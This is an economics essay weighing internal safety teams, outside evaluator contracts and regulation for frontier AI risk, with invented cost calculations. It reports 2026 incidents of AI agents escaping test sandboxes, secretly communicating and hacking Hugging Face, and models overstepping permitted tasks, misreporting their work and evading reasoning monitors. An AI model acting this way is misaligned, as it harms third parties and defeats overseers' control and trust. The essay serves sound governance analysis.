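# Choosing among internal safety teams, contracts and regulation for managing frontier AI risks

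## What are the three arrangements, and what does each cost?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that develop them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that has trained a new model must decide whether its own employees may work with it, and later whether to release it to the public. Either step can harm people who have no dealings with the company. The company can leave managing these risks to an internal safety team, which includes the employees who test and monitor its models and the committees through which they act. It can also sign contracts that give outsiders a role, or the state can regulate it. Each of these arrangements assigns who decides about a risk, who checks the decision and who can enforce it.

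### One decision under each arrangement

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2026 with a model called Astra. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), Astra did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out "critical" ability in cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model before release. By 1 September, the company had settled on the critical rating, according to its *Path to Astra*. It wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

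With an internal safety team, the company makes the decisions itself. Under OpenAI's own safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The committee can also delay a release until the company has dealt with its safety concerns, according to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, because in tests it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for and sometimes misreported what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI could do this without outside agreement, but no outside evaluator could have required it.

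Letting employees use a model is a separate decision from releasing it to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model leaves isolated research for internal use and another before public release. Internal use is a significant step because employees may connect the model to the company's code, its internal messages and much of the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same announcement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on releases. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes outside oversight of internal use as limited.

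A contract can let outsiders assess a company's AI models from inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They are to serve as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved partway through training. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

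Under most contracts that AI companies have signed so far, the company still makes the decision. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They propose a contract that would let an outside supervisor halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. The supervisor would be paid from a pooled fund so that no single laboratory controls the pay. Insurance and purchasing contracts provide a looser check, because an insurer can refuse cover and a customer can refuse to buy. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, include insurance, procurement and auditing among the ways private parties can govern AI.

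The state can intervene at any point in the decision. It can require a procedure. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in part because California and the European Union expect the company to document how it assesses severe risks. The state can also do the checking itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) commented on a proposal that would require testing before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. Finally, the state can sue to stop a practice. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the company's AI agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The state wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the risky practices it alleges (Associated Press,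 *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

So a law can leave the final decision with the company just as completely as an evaluator's contract does. But a legal duty binds the company even if it never agreed, while an evaluator gets access only with the company's consent and may not get it again if the company changes its mind.

### Why harm to strangers changes the problem

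Some of the severe risks come from misuse: someone could use a capable model to help make a biological or chemical weapon, or to attack the computers that run a hospital or a power grid. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a harm as severe if, for example, a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

Other risks can arise without a malicious user. A model may act outside human control, so that people cannot reliably direct, change or shut it down. This can begin during testing or internal use, before any customer has used the model, so the first half of the company's decision matters as much as the second.

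In either case most of the victims would probably be strangers to the company. Economists call such a harm an externality because it falls on people who are not party to the decision that causes it. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* gives the standard example, which goes back to the economist Ronald Coase. A rancher can sell each steer for $300. The first costs $100 to raise, the second $150, and so on up to $300 for the fifth. Each steer also tramples $100 worth of a neighbour's crops. The rancher doesn't pay for the crops, so he keeps five steers. Once the crop damage is counted, the third steer only breaks even, and the fourth and fifth lose $50 and $100, a total loss of $150.

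The rancher has counted every cost he bears, and a more careful rancher would still keep five. Frontier AI is more than a management question for the same reason. A company's safety team may estimate the danger correctly, and its leaders may still accept more risk than the public would, because much of the loss would fall on people outside the company.

The people at risk are too numerous to bargain with the company or pay it to hold back, as two neighbours might. A large cyberattack might harm anyone with a bank account or a hospital record, and these people cannot all negotiate with OpenAI. Galiani makes the same point about a polluted river, where there are too many parties to bargain. A contract between a company and its evaluators also leaves out the people at risk, unless someone writes their interests into it.

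The analogy has limits. An AI company does bear part of the harm it causes, through lawsuits, lost customers and the harm to its own owners and staff. The risk is also harder to measure, because the rancher's neighbour can count trampled crops, while nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model contributes to a catastrophe. Some of the harm surely falls on people outside the company, but it is much harder to know how much.

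### Operating, monitoring and switching

*Operating cost* is the staff, computing power, fees, paperwork and delay involved in running an arrangement. For a company deciding about a new model, delay can be the most visible of these. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported in August that OpenAI slowed its testing after the July incident and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and reached the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its new requirements slow its releases.

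*Monitoring cost* is what it takes to learn whether the people in an arrangement do what they are meant to do. AI companies also use "monitoring" for software that watches a model for suspicious behaviour, but that software is part of a safety team's operating cost. Monitoring cost covers checking whether the company runs the software and acts on its alarms. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, which is 24 person-months of skilled work from one of the four evaluators. The public will not learn everything the six learn, since OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

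*Switching cost* is what an organization spends or loses in moving from one arrangement to another, including time without working protection. On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days later, on 16 November, and Mowshowitz argues that they still fall short of the promise. During those nine weeks, OpenAI had to rely on the earlier checks. Moving to rules imposed by a court takes longer still. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and California's attorney general served a subpoena in October and sued in mid-November. No court had ruled on anything by then, as International Business Times UK noted in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

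Every arrangement has all of these costs, but they fall in different places.

| Arrangement | Operating cost | Monitoring cost | Switching cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Salaries, computing power for tests, delayed training and releases | Fairly low for the company's leaders, who can ask their own staff; high for anyone outside | Loss of people who know the models well, if their work moves elsewhere |
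| Contract with outsiders | Fees, negotiation, secure workspace and access | Checking that evaluators are competent and independent, and that the company shows them what it promised | Time to agree new terms and for newcomers to learn the company's systems |
| Public regulation | Public staff, company paperwork, waiting for tests or approvals | Inspections and subpoenas, plus the effort of watching the regulator | Time to pass laws or win court cases, and to rebuild company procedures around them |

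### Cost to the company and cost to society

That table doesn't show who bears each cost. The private cost of a decision is the part that falls on whoever makes it, and the social cost is the total cost to everyone. The rancher's fifth steer has a private cost of $300 and a social cost of $400.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the company with the new model from the earlier example could postpone its release by a month for more tests. The delay would cost the company $100 million in profit and its customers $50 million in delayed benefits. If the tests would lower the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point, they would save society $200 million on average, which is more than the $150 million total cost of the delay. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the damage from a disaster, the delay would save it $20 million on average and cost it $100 million,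 so it will release now.

The delay can also cost the company more than it costs society. If customers turn to a rival during that month, the rival gains much of the profit the company loses. The delay may also improve safety less if the rival's model is just as dangerous. But a government test can be cheap for the company while taxpayers pay for it, so a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule costs little overall.

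Restraint can also fall on the party that has to spend more to prevent the harm. Galiani retells another of Coase's examples, in which a factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. The factory could remove the smoke for $90, while the neighbours could avoid the harm for $40. A $100 tax on the smoke leads the factory to spend the $90, more than twice what was needed. Something similar could happen with AI if the owners of vulnerable software can repair it for less than it costs to hold a model back. It is harder to think of a cheap way for the public to protect itself against a new biological weapon.

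### Which task goes to whom

Few real systems use only one arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers. Each company runs controls on its models, has an internal team check them, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee oversee all of this. The government brought the companies together but left nearly everything to them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord is voluntary and provides for no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing.

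A law that requires a company to hire an auditor also combines all three arrangements, but in different proportions. The state requires the audit, a contract names the auditor and sets the price, and the company's own staff supply most of the evidence. It is more useful to ask who sets the standard, who runs the tests, who checks them, who can stop the model and who pays if it does harm, because calling the result "regulation" or "private auditing" tells a reader little.

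Testing a model like Astra takes close access and rare skills, which the company already has, while stopping it takes someone who is able to refuse even when a release is worth a great deal of money. A company could keep running its own tests while an outsider held the power to stop a release. Each such division of the work would have its own operating, monitoring and switching costs.

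## How do economists choose between a firm, a contract and a public authority?

Economists developed their answer by studying a simpler case than AI, a manufacturer deciding whether to make a part or buy it. They compare the total cost of each way of organising the work, including transaction costs, which are the costs of reaching agreements and enforcing them. Transaction-cost economics is the study of how these costs shape organisations. It grew out of the question of why companies exist.

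### Why some work happens inside a company

Coase's Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production* (1991), returns to a question from his student days in London. If prices coordinate an economy without anybody in charge, as his teacher held, why did companies pay managers to coordinate? Many Western economists also said nobody could run Russia as one big factory, although some Western factories were already extremely large.

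*The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937) argues that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and make a separate contract for each exchange. An employer can replace many of those contracts with one, in which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. A manager can then move a worker to another department without bidding for the worker's time.

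Organising work within a firm saves most when the buyer can't yet say what they will want. The longer a contract runs, the harder it is to forecast the buyer's needs, so the parties describe the service in general terms and the buyer settles the details later. Coase thought this mattered more for labour than for goods, since a buyer can usually specify the main features of goods in advance.

Testing a new AI model is this kind of work. When a model in training at OpenAI got around its network restrictions in September 2026, the company could assign employees to the problem immediately. An outside evaluator might first have had to negotiate its access to the training system, its fee and what it could publish.

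Coase also explained why one giant firm doesn't do everything. He argued that as a firm takes on more tasks, each new one tends to cost more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people. The firm stops growing when one more task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy from outside. An AI company may therefore be better off employing people to test its models every day and hiring a specialist laboratory for occasional questions about dangerous viruses.

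Government rules can shift the boundary between what a firm does itself and what it buys from others. Coase's example was a sales tax, which applies when a firm buys a part but not when it makes the part itself, so the tax encourages firms to grow. A safety law that applied only to released models would likewise give companies a reason to keep their most capable models for internal use.

### Comparing remedies that all have costs

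Employment is between people who have agreed to deal with each other, so harm to strangers needs a different analysis. If bargaining cost nothing, a factory and its neighbours would reach whatever arrangement produced the most value, whichever side held the legal rights at the start. Coase (1960) began from that case in *The Problem of Social Cost* but called it very unrealistic. Real parties must find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. These steps can easily cost more than the bargain is worth.

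Coase compared bargaining with three alternatives. The first is for one firm to buy all the activities concerned, so that its accounts include both the business that makes the smoke and the damage the smoke does. This suits harms such as noise and smell, where it is hard to write a contract saying how much a neighbour may make. But smoke can affect far more people than one firm could bring under its control, and an AI company can't buy every hospital and power grid that a cyberattack might reach.

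The government can order people to act. Coase called it a super-firm of a very special kind, because it directs resources by administrative decision and can use the police to enforce its decisions. He also warned that an agency faces political pressure and no competitor, and that it will apply its general rules to some cases they plainly don't fit. The last option is to do nothing, which is best when every remedy would cost more than it gains.

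Coase saw a place for regulation, although people sometimes read him as an opponent of it. He believed that economists overestimated its advantages, but added that this belief was not enough to determine where regulation should stop. He thought regulation was particularly likely to help when a harm affects many people, as a disaster involving frontier AI would. In his Nobel lecture he proposed judging regulation by "what real governments actually do". For AI, that means comparing a company's safety team, working under commercial pressure, with an agency that has the staff and budget a legislature would really provide.

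### What makes a task hard to contract for

Economists could use Coase's theory to explain any arrangement after the fact, but not to predict which one would be chosen, because almost any arrangement saves somebody some transaction cost. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) tried to fix this by asking how tasks differ in uncertainty, frequency, and how much the parties invest in one particular relationship.

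Williamson assumed that people can't foresee everything and that some will mislead others or break a promise when it benefits them. If people could foresee everything, they could write a contract to cover every event. Even without that foresight, a general promise to act in the parties' joint interest would be enough if everyone were reliable. Since neither condition holds, people sign incomplete contracts, which leave some future situations unsettled because nobody could foresee or describe them.

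Gaps in a contract cost the parties money after they sign it. The opening chapter of *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* describes a contract that calls for one action when later events show both sides that another would be better. They still have to agree how to split the gain from changing it. Because each has a reason to bargain hard, they may settle on a third option that falls short of what they could have had. For example, an evaluator's contract might call for tests of a model's hacking skills when early results suggest that its willingness to deceive testers is the greater danger. Both sides may want to change the tests but disagree about who pays and how long the release must wait.

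Relationship-specific investment makes such bargaining harder. It is spending on skills, tools or access that loses most of its value if the relationship ends. Williamson quotes the economist Alfred Marshall's example of a head clerk who knows one business so well that losing him might cost it several times his salary, though he could probably not earn half that salary anywhere else. Each side can use the other's dependence to extract better terms, which economists call hold-up.

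Many suppliers may compete for a first contract. By the time it comes up for renewal, the winner has learned things that its rivals haven't, and the buyer has far less choice. Apollo's six people are likely to gain this kind of advantage during their four months at OpenAI. Their knowledge of OpenAI's code would be of little use at Google, though their skill at detecting deceptive models would be useful anywhere. OpenAI could use the prospect of renewal to press for gentler findings, and Apollo could ask for a higher fee because no newcomer could start work as quickly.

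Companies can reduce this dependence by redesigning a product to make it less specific to one relationship, at some loss of performance (Tadelis and Williamson, 2012, *Transaction Cost Economics*). AI companies could give every evaluator the same tools and test format. Evaluators would then be easier to replace, but they might miss problems that only appear in one company's systems.

Tadelis and Williamson build a small model from the probability that events will force the parties to renegotiate and the probability that the buyer can't then find another supplier. The buyer pays the extra cost of adapting only when both happen. As an invented example, suppose half of all evaluation contracts need changing partway through. If the chance of finding no replacement is 80%, then 40% of contracts incur this cost. For a standard test that many organisations can run, that chance might be 10%, and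 only 5% of contracts would incur it.

People can also create uncertainty on purpose, by concealing or distorting what they know. Coase wrote in 1937 that we can imagine a system in which businesses buy all their advice as they need it. Williamson objected that trade in information is especially open to this kind of abuse. In a safety evaluation, the company can withhold records that would look bad, and the evaluator can express more confidence than its tests support.

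Frequency is harder to interpret because it can favor either a firm or a contract, so Tadelis and Williamson set it aside. A company that tests models every week can spread the cost of a permanent team over a lot of work. But frequent dealings also give an outside supplier a reputation to protect, which makes contracts safer. An evaluator that depends on repeat business from an AI company, however, may care more about its reputation with that company than with the public.

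### Where the cost curves cross

*Comparative Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1991) plots the cost of organising work against how specific an investment is to one relationship, with separate rising curves for market, hybrid and hierarchy. A market is an ordinary purchase between independent parties, a hybrid is a long-term contract between parties that stay separate but depend on each other, and a hierarchy is a single firm.

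The market curve starts lowest and climbs fastest. Buying a standard test takes little management, but an ordinary purchase works poorly once the parties can't easily replace each other. The hierarchy curve starts highest, because managers and procedures cost money even when the work is simple, and it climbs slowest. The hybrid curve is between the other two in both starting height and slope. The market is therefore cheapest until its curve crosses the hybrid's, the hybrid is cheapest from there until its curve crosses the hierarchy's, and the hierarchy is cheapest after that.

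Ménard (2004) quotes Williamson's 1985 admission that he had once thought hybrids, the middle option, were unstable but now believed they were much more common. OpenAI's agreements with its embedded evaluators look like hybrids, since Apollo and the other evaluators remain independent while working inside the company for months. If the work required years of learning about one company's systems, it would be better done in-house, according to the diagram.

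A single firm is good at coordination because a manager can settle problems with an order, which a department can't challenge in court. Tadelis and Williamson give the example of Boeing, which relied on outside suppliers more heavily than ever before for its 787 airliner. The suppliers were preoccupied with their own problems, serious delays followed, and Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009.

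The same power is also a danger for safety work, because a manager who can order a team to run another test can also order it to stop testing. The company might promise to leave the team alone except in emergencies, but Tadelis and Williamson explain why such promises are weak. They consider a firm that buys a supplier and promises to intervene only when this would produce a net gain. The new owner controls the accounts and can misreport the circumstances, so nothing in the arrangement makes it keep the promise.

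A more basic limit is that the curves include only the costs to the buyer and the supplier. Williamson wrote that where private and social costs differ, social costs should govern any recommendation. His theory explains well why AI companies do most of their testing themselves, but it gives much less reason to let them decide alone what to release.

### When a public body should step in

Williamson's *Public and Private Bureaucracies* (1999) examines government agencies, with foreign affairs as its main case. A president needs loyalty and honesty from diplomats more than low cost, and Williamson called these qualities probity. A contractor with strong reasons to save money might neglect them. Public agencies offer secure jobs, weak financial rewards and a great deal of procedure, which are drawbacks in most work but help protect probity. Williamson still treated the public agency as a last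 resort, for tasks that contracts, private firms and regulated firms would handle worse. In AI, the best candidates for a public agency are probably tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons, where a leak could do lasting damage.

A government that wants testing done must also choose between its own employees and a contractor. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies this choice using the example of prisons. A contract can't specify everything about how guards should treat prisoners. The contractor keeps what it saves, so it has a strong reason to cut costs, even where quality suffers, and to find improvements. A government employee has weaker reasons to do either. Public provision does better when cost-cutting would badly damage quality and new ideas matter little.

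A contract for AI testing can require 1,000 test questions, but it can't require an evaluator to be curious about one strange answer, and a contractor on a fixed fee may prefer not to look. Paying for time spent would reduce that temptation, but also the incentive to work efficiently. On the other hand, methods for testing AI are still immature and need inventive people, which favours private organisations. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so someone has to judge.

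Regulation sets requirements in advance. The state can also wait until harm occurs and make whoever caused it pay, which is called liability. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which is better.

| Condition | What it favours | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Liability if companies know more than the state, regulation if the state knows more | Companies know their own models best, but an agency may know more about weapons |
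| Ability to pay | Regulation if the harm could exceed what the company owns | A catastrophe could bankrupt the company that contributed to it |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Regulation if the company might escape one | Victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model |
| Administrative cost | Usually liability, because courts have work to do only after harm | Supervising a few companies may cost little beside the possible damage |

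Economists call a company judgment-proof if it couldn't pay for the full harm it might cause. For the worst AI disasters, this problem and the difficulty of tracing harm to its source are both reasons to prefer regulation. Companies' greater knowledge of their own risks is at least some reason to prefer liability.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, explained why liability and regulation generally work better together than alone. A regulator who can't tell which companies are riskier will set a standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability lets each company act on what it knows about its own risk, but a company that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages will take too little care. A legal minimum makes such companies take more care, while the threat of a lawsuit gives a company with unusually high risks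 a reason to do more than the minimum. There are so few frontier AI companies that a regulator could study each one closely, so ill-fitting standards may be a less serious problem in AI than in an industry with thousands of firms.

Any such regulator could also misuse its powers. *The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) describes institutions as a trade-off between disorder, which is the harm that private parties do to one another, and dictatorship, which is the harm that the state and its officials do. Each step from private discipline to lawsuits, then to regulation, and then to state ownership reduces disorder but increases the scope for state abuse. The best choice has the lowest total harm from the two, and it varies between countries because some can keep order with less state power.

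More dangerous AI models increase the possible disorder, which is a reason for more state control. But an agency that could inspect every frontier model and halt any of them could also punish a company for its politics, or demand its help with surveillance. A country with independent courts can give an agency such powers more safely than a country without them.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these costs interact. The yearly social cost of an arrangement is *O* + *M* + *pH*, where *O* is its yearly operating cost, *M* is its yearly monitoring cost, *p* is the yearly probability of a disaster with the arrangement in place, and *H* is the harm the disaster would cause. The figures here are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise.

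| Arrangement | *O* | *M* | *p* | Total if *H* is $10 billion | Total if *H* is $24 billion | Total if *H* is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | 100 | 10 | 2% | 310 | 590 | 1,110 |
| Contract | 150 | 40 | 1.5% | 340 | 550 | 940 |
| Regulation | 250 | 100 | 1% | 450 | 590 | 850 |

Moving from the internal team to the contract adds $80 million a year and lowers the risk by half a percentage point. Half a percent of $16 billion is $80 million, so the internal team is cheapest for harms below $16 billion and the contract becomes cheaper above that. Regulation adds another $160 million a year and lowers the risk by another half point, so it is worth the money once the harm exceeds $32 billion.

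Suppose that, as in the earlier example of a delayed release, the company expects to bear only a tenth of the harm ($5 billion out of $50 billion) but pays all the operating and monitoring costs. The internal team then costs the company 210 a year, the contract 265 and regulation 400, so it keeps the internal team even though that is the most expensive choice for society. It would choose the contract if it bore more than 32% of the harm, and regulation if it bore more than 64%. It would also prefer regulation to its internal team if taxpayers covered enough of the operating and monitoring costs to bring the company's share below 160, though regulation would still cost society 850.

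For a harm of $50 billion, regulation saves society 90 a year compared with the contract, so a switch that costs 300 takes 3.3 years to pay for itself. Switching from the internal team to regulation at the same cost would save 260 a year and pay for itself in about 14 months. A society that already has good contracts therefore has less to gain from regulation than one that relies on companies alone.

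Weaker protection during a switch can cost more than the legal and set-up work. Suppose the 300 covers only that work, and for six months during the change the risk is 3% a year, twice the rate under the contract. The extra expected harm is 375, which raises the full cost of switching to 675. Society then needs seven and a half years to recover that cost.

### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows the probabilities. With a harm of $50 billion, regulation beats the contract only if it brings the yearly risk below 1.18%. A government could not tell from the record of past disasters whether a new rule had reduced the risk to 1% or only to 1.2%. Williamson argued that economists can often manage without exact figures, because they only need to know which of two arrangements costs more. That helps with salaries and paperwork, but the choice here depends on the difference in risk, which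 is unknown.

Multiplying probability by harm also assumes that society can recover from every disaster. A yearly risk of 2% adds up to about an 18% chance of at least one disaster in ten years, compared with about 10% for a yearly risk of 1%. If the disaster killed millions of people or permanently ended human control over AI, no later savings could make up for it. Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. A company that delays a release can still release the model next month, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The formula leaves out this reason to delay while people are still learning about the risk.

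Finally, the arrangements depend on one another. A regulator needs records that the company's safety staff produce, and an evaluator's contract is more useful where a court will enforce it. If the company cut its safety staff once a regulator took over, the risk might never fall to 1%. The risk may also rise because rival companies are racing to release their models.

Dependence can also benefit society. Suppose a law required an outside audit but left most of the testing to the company. If this arrangement cost $180 million to operate and $60 million to monitor, and lowered the yearly risk of a $50 billion harm to 1.1%, the total cost, including expected harm, would be $790 million. That is $60 million less than regulation alone.

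## When do internal safety teams work, and when do they fail?

An internal safety team has to find a danger, explain it to people who can act, and sometimes persuade them to give up a profitable launch.

### From a test result to a decision

The process starts with a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Astra received OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity rating because it found and exploited unknown flaws on its own. A model can also receive that rating if, given only a goal, it plans and carries out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

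Employees then test each new model against these definitions. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Specialists also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

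These tests measure what a model can do. OpenAI also tests for alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, models like Astra must now undergo an alignment evaluation before employees may use them.

OpenAI keeps monitoring its models after people start using them because nobody can test every situation in advance. Its monitoring software checks both the reasoning that current models write out before they act and the actions themselves, and alerts staff to anything suspicious. According to IT之家, the company has also built a control that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

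Staff set out the evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so less senior staff could settle some of them. The group passes the rest to top management.

A warning may pass through several people before it reaches someone who can act on it, and each may leave out something that seemed minor. A company can shorten the route by letting junior staff stop a test themselves, but it will then stop more tests unnecessarily.

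### What insiders can do, and what it costs

Employees can learn about a model by working with it every day. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on long tasks. During limited use inside the company, employees saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and, without having to renegotiate a contract, turned the failures into new tests. It also began monitoring the whole course of a task before restoring limited access.

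Insiders can also act fast. When an OpenAI model in training reached the internet on 20 September 2026, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and staff stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the September alert was in that class, staff took about two hours longer than the company's own standard allows.

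Safety work can also delay a company's other work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It did not restart a large training run until 28 August, 38 days after it had admitted its part in the break-in. Employees reviewed research tasks one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not continue their work until the new requirements were met (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The September pause added another 11 days.

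The amount of staff and computing power used for safety is harder to see. OpenAI wrote in August that it had moved employees into safety work and was using significantly more computing power for monitoring, but it gave no figures for either.

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that it never received the promised share. Outsiders could hardly check the promise because it was spread over four years, and OpenAI continued to decide who got the chips.

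### The model that OpenAI held back

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a safety team can stop a launch. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The model was less likely than its predecessor to give up on a difficult task, a trait customers want, but more likely to continue without permission. It did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The company announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

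It is hard to know how much of this was the safety team's doing. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and that OpenAI had paused training a week earlier after its agents entered government websites without authorisation. A safety team might have had less influence without these events.

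The faults would also have hurt OpenAI's own customers, who don't want an assistant that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. The safety team and the sales team therefore had some of the same reasons to hold it back. We can't infer from the decision what OpenAI would do with a model that customers liked but that put other people in danger.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the software that checks its reasoning. Concern about honest reporting had been one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good grounds to judge the successor safer overall, but outsiders can't tell whether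 it applied the same standard in November as in September.

### Seven weeks of warnings

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept its tests running despite weeks of warnings. The company was measuring the hacking skills of several models, mainly an experimental one that it never meant to release. It wanted each AI agent, a model working on a task by itself, to stay off the internet and away from the other agents. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

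A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to the same message board, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and later rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the leaders handling this incident didn't know the message board existed or understand what the agents' communication meant.

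By 8 July the agents were in contact again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. They eventually ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into part of OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

Hugging Face caught the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI began to stop the tests only after its monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), a blogger who reconstructed the events from an OpenAI talk, the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them.

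Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. More than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly reached a similar view of the delay.

OpenAI failed here at coordination, which should be a single firm's strength. A manager can't order people to fix a problem without knowing it exists. One team had seen the agents' messages, but the leaders repairing the damage had not heard about them.

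OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have helped. The company was already using it on many training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these tests. When OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This result slightly overstates how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved it using knowledge of what the agents did.

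OpenAI had a reason to switch off some safeguards, since it wanted to measure the models' full abilities, but that doesn't explain why nobody monitored the agents' reasoning. A possible explanation is that customers complain about the models they use, while nobody outside OpenAI knew about an experimental one.

The company learned from the incident, but it took a serious break-in at another company to prompt the changes. It wrote clearer rules on when to report a concern, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. When another model reached the internet in September, staff stopped it within hours.

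### What searches and monitors miss

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model read, wrote and did) from tests in which it thought its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations.

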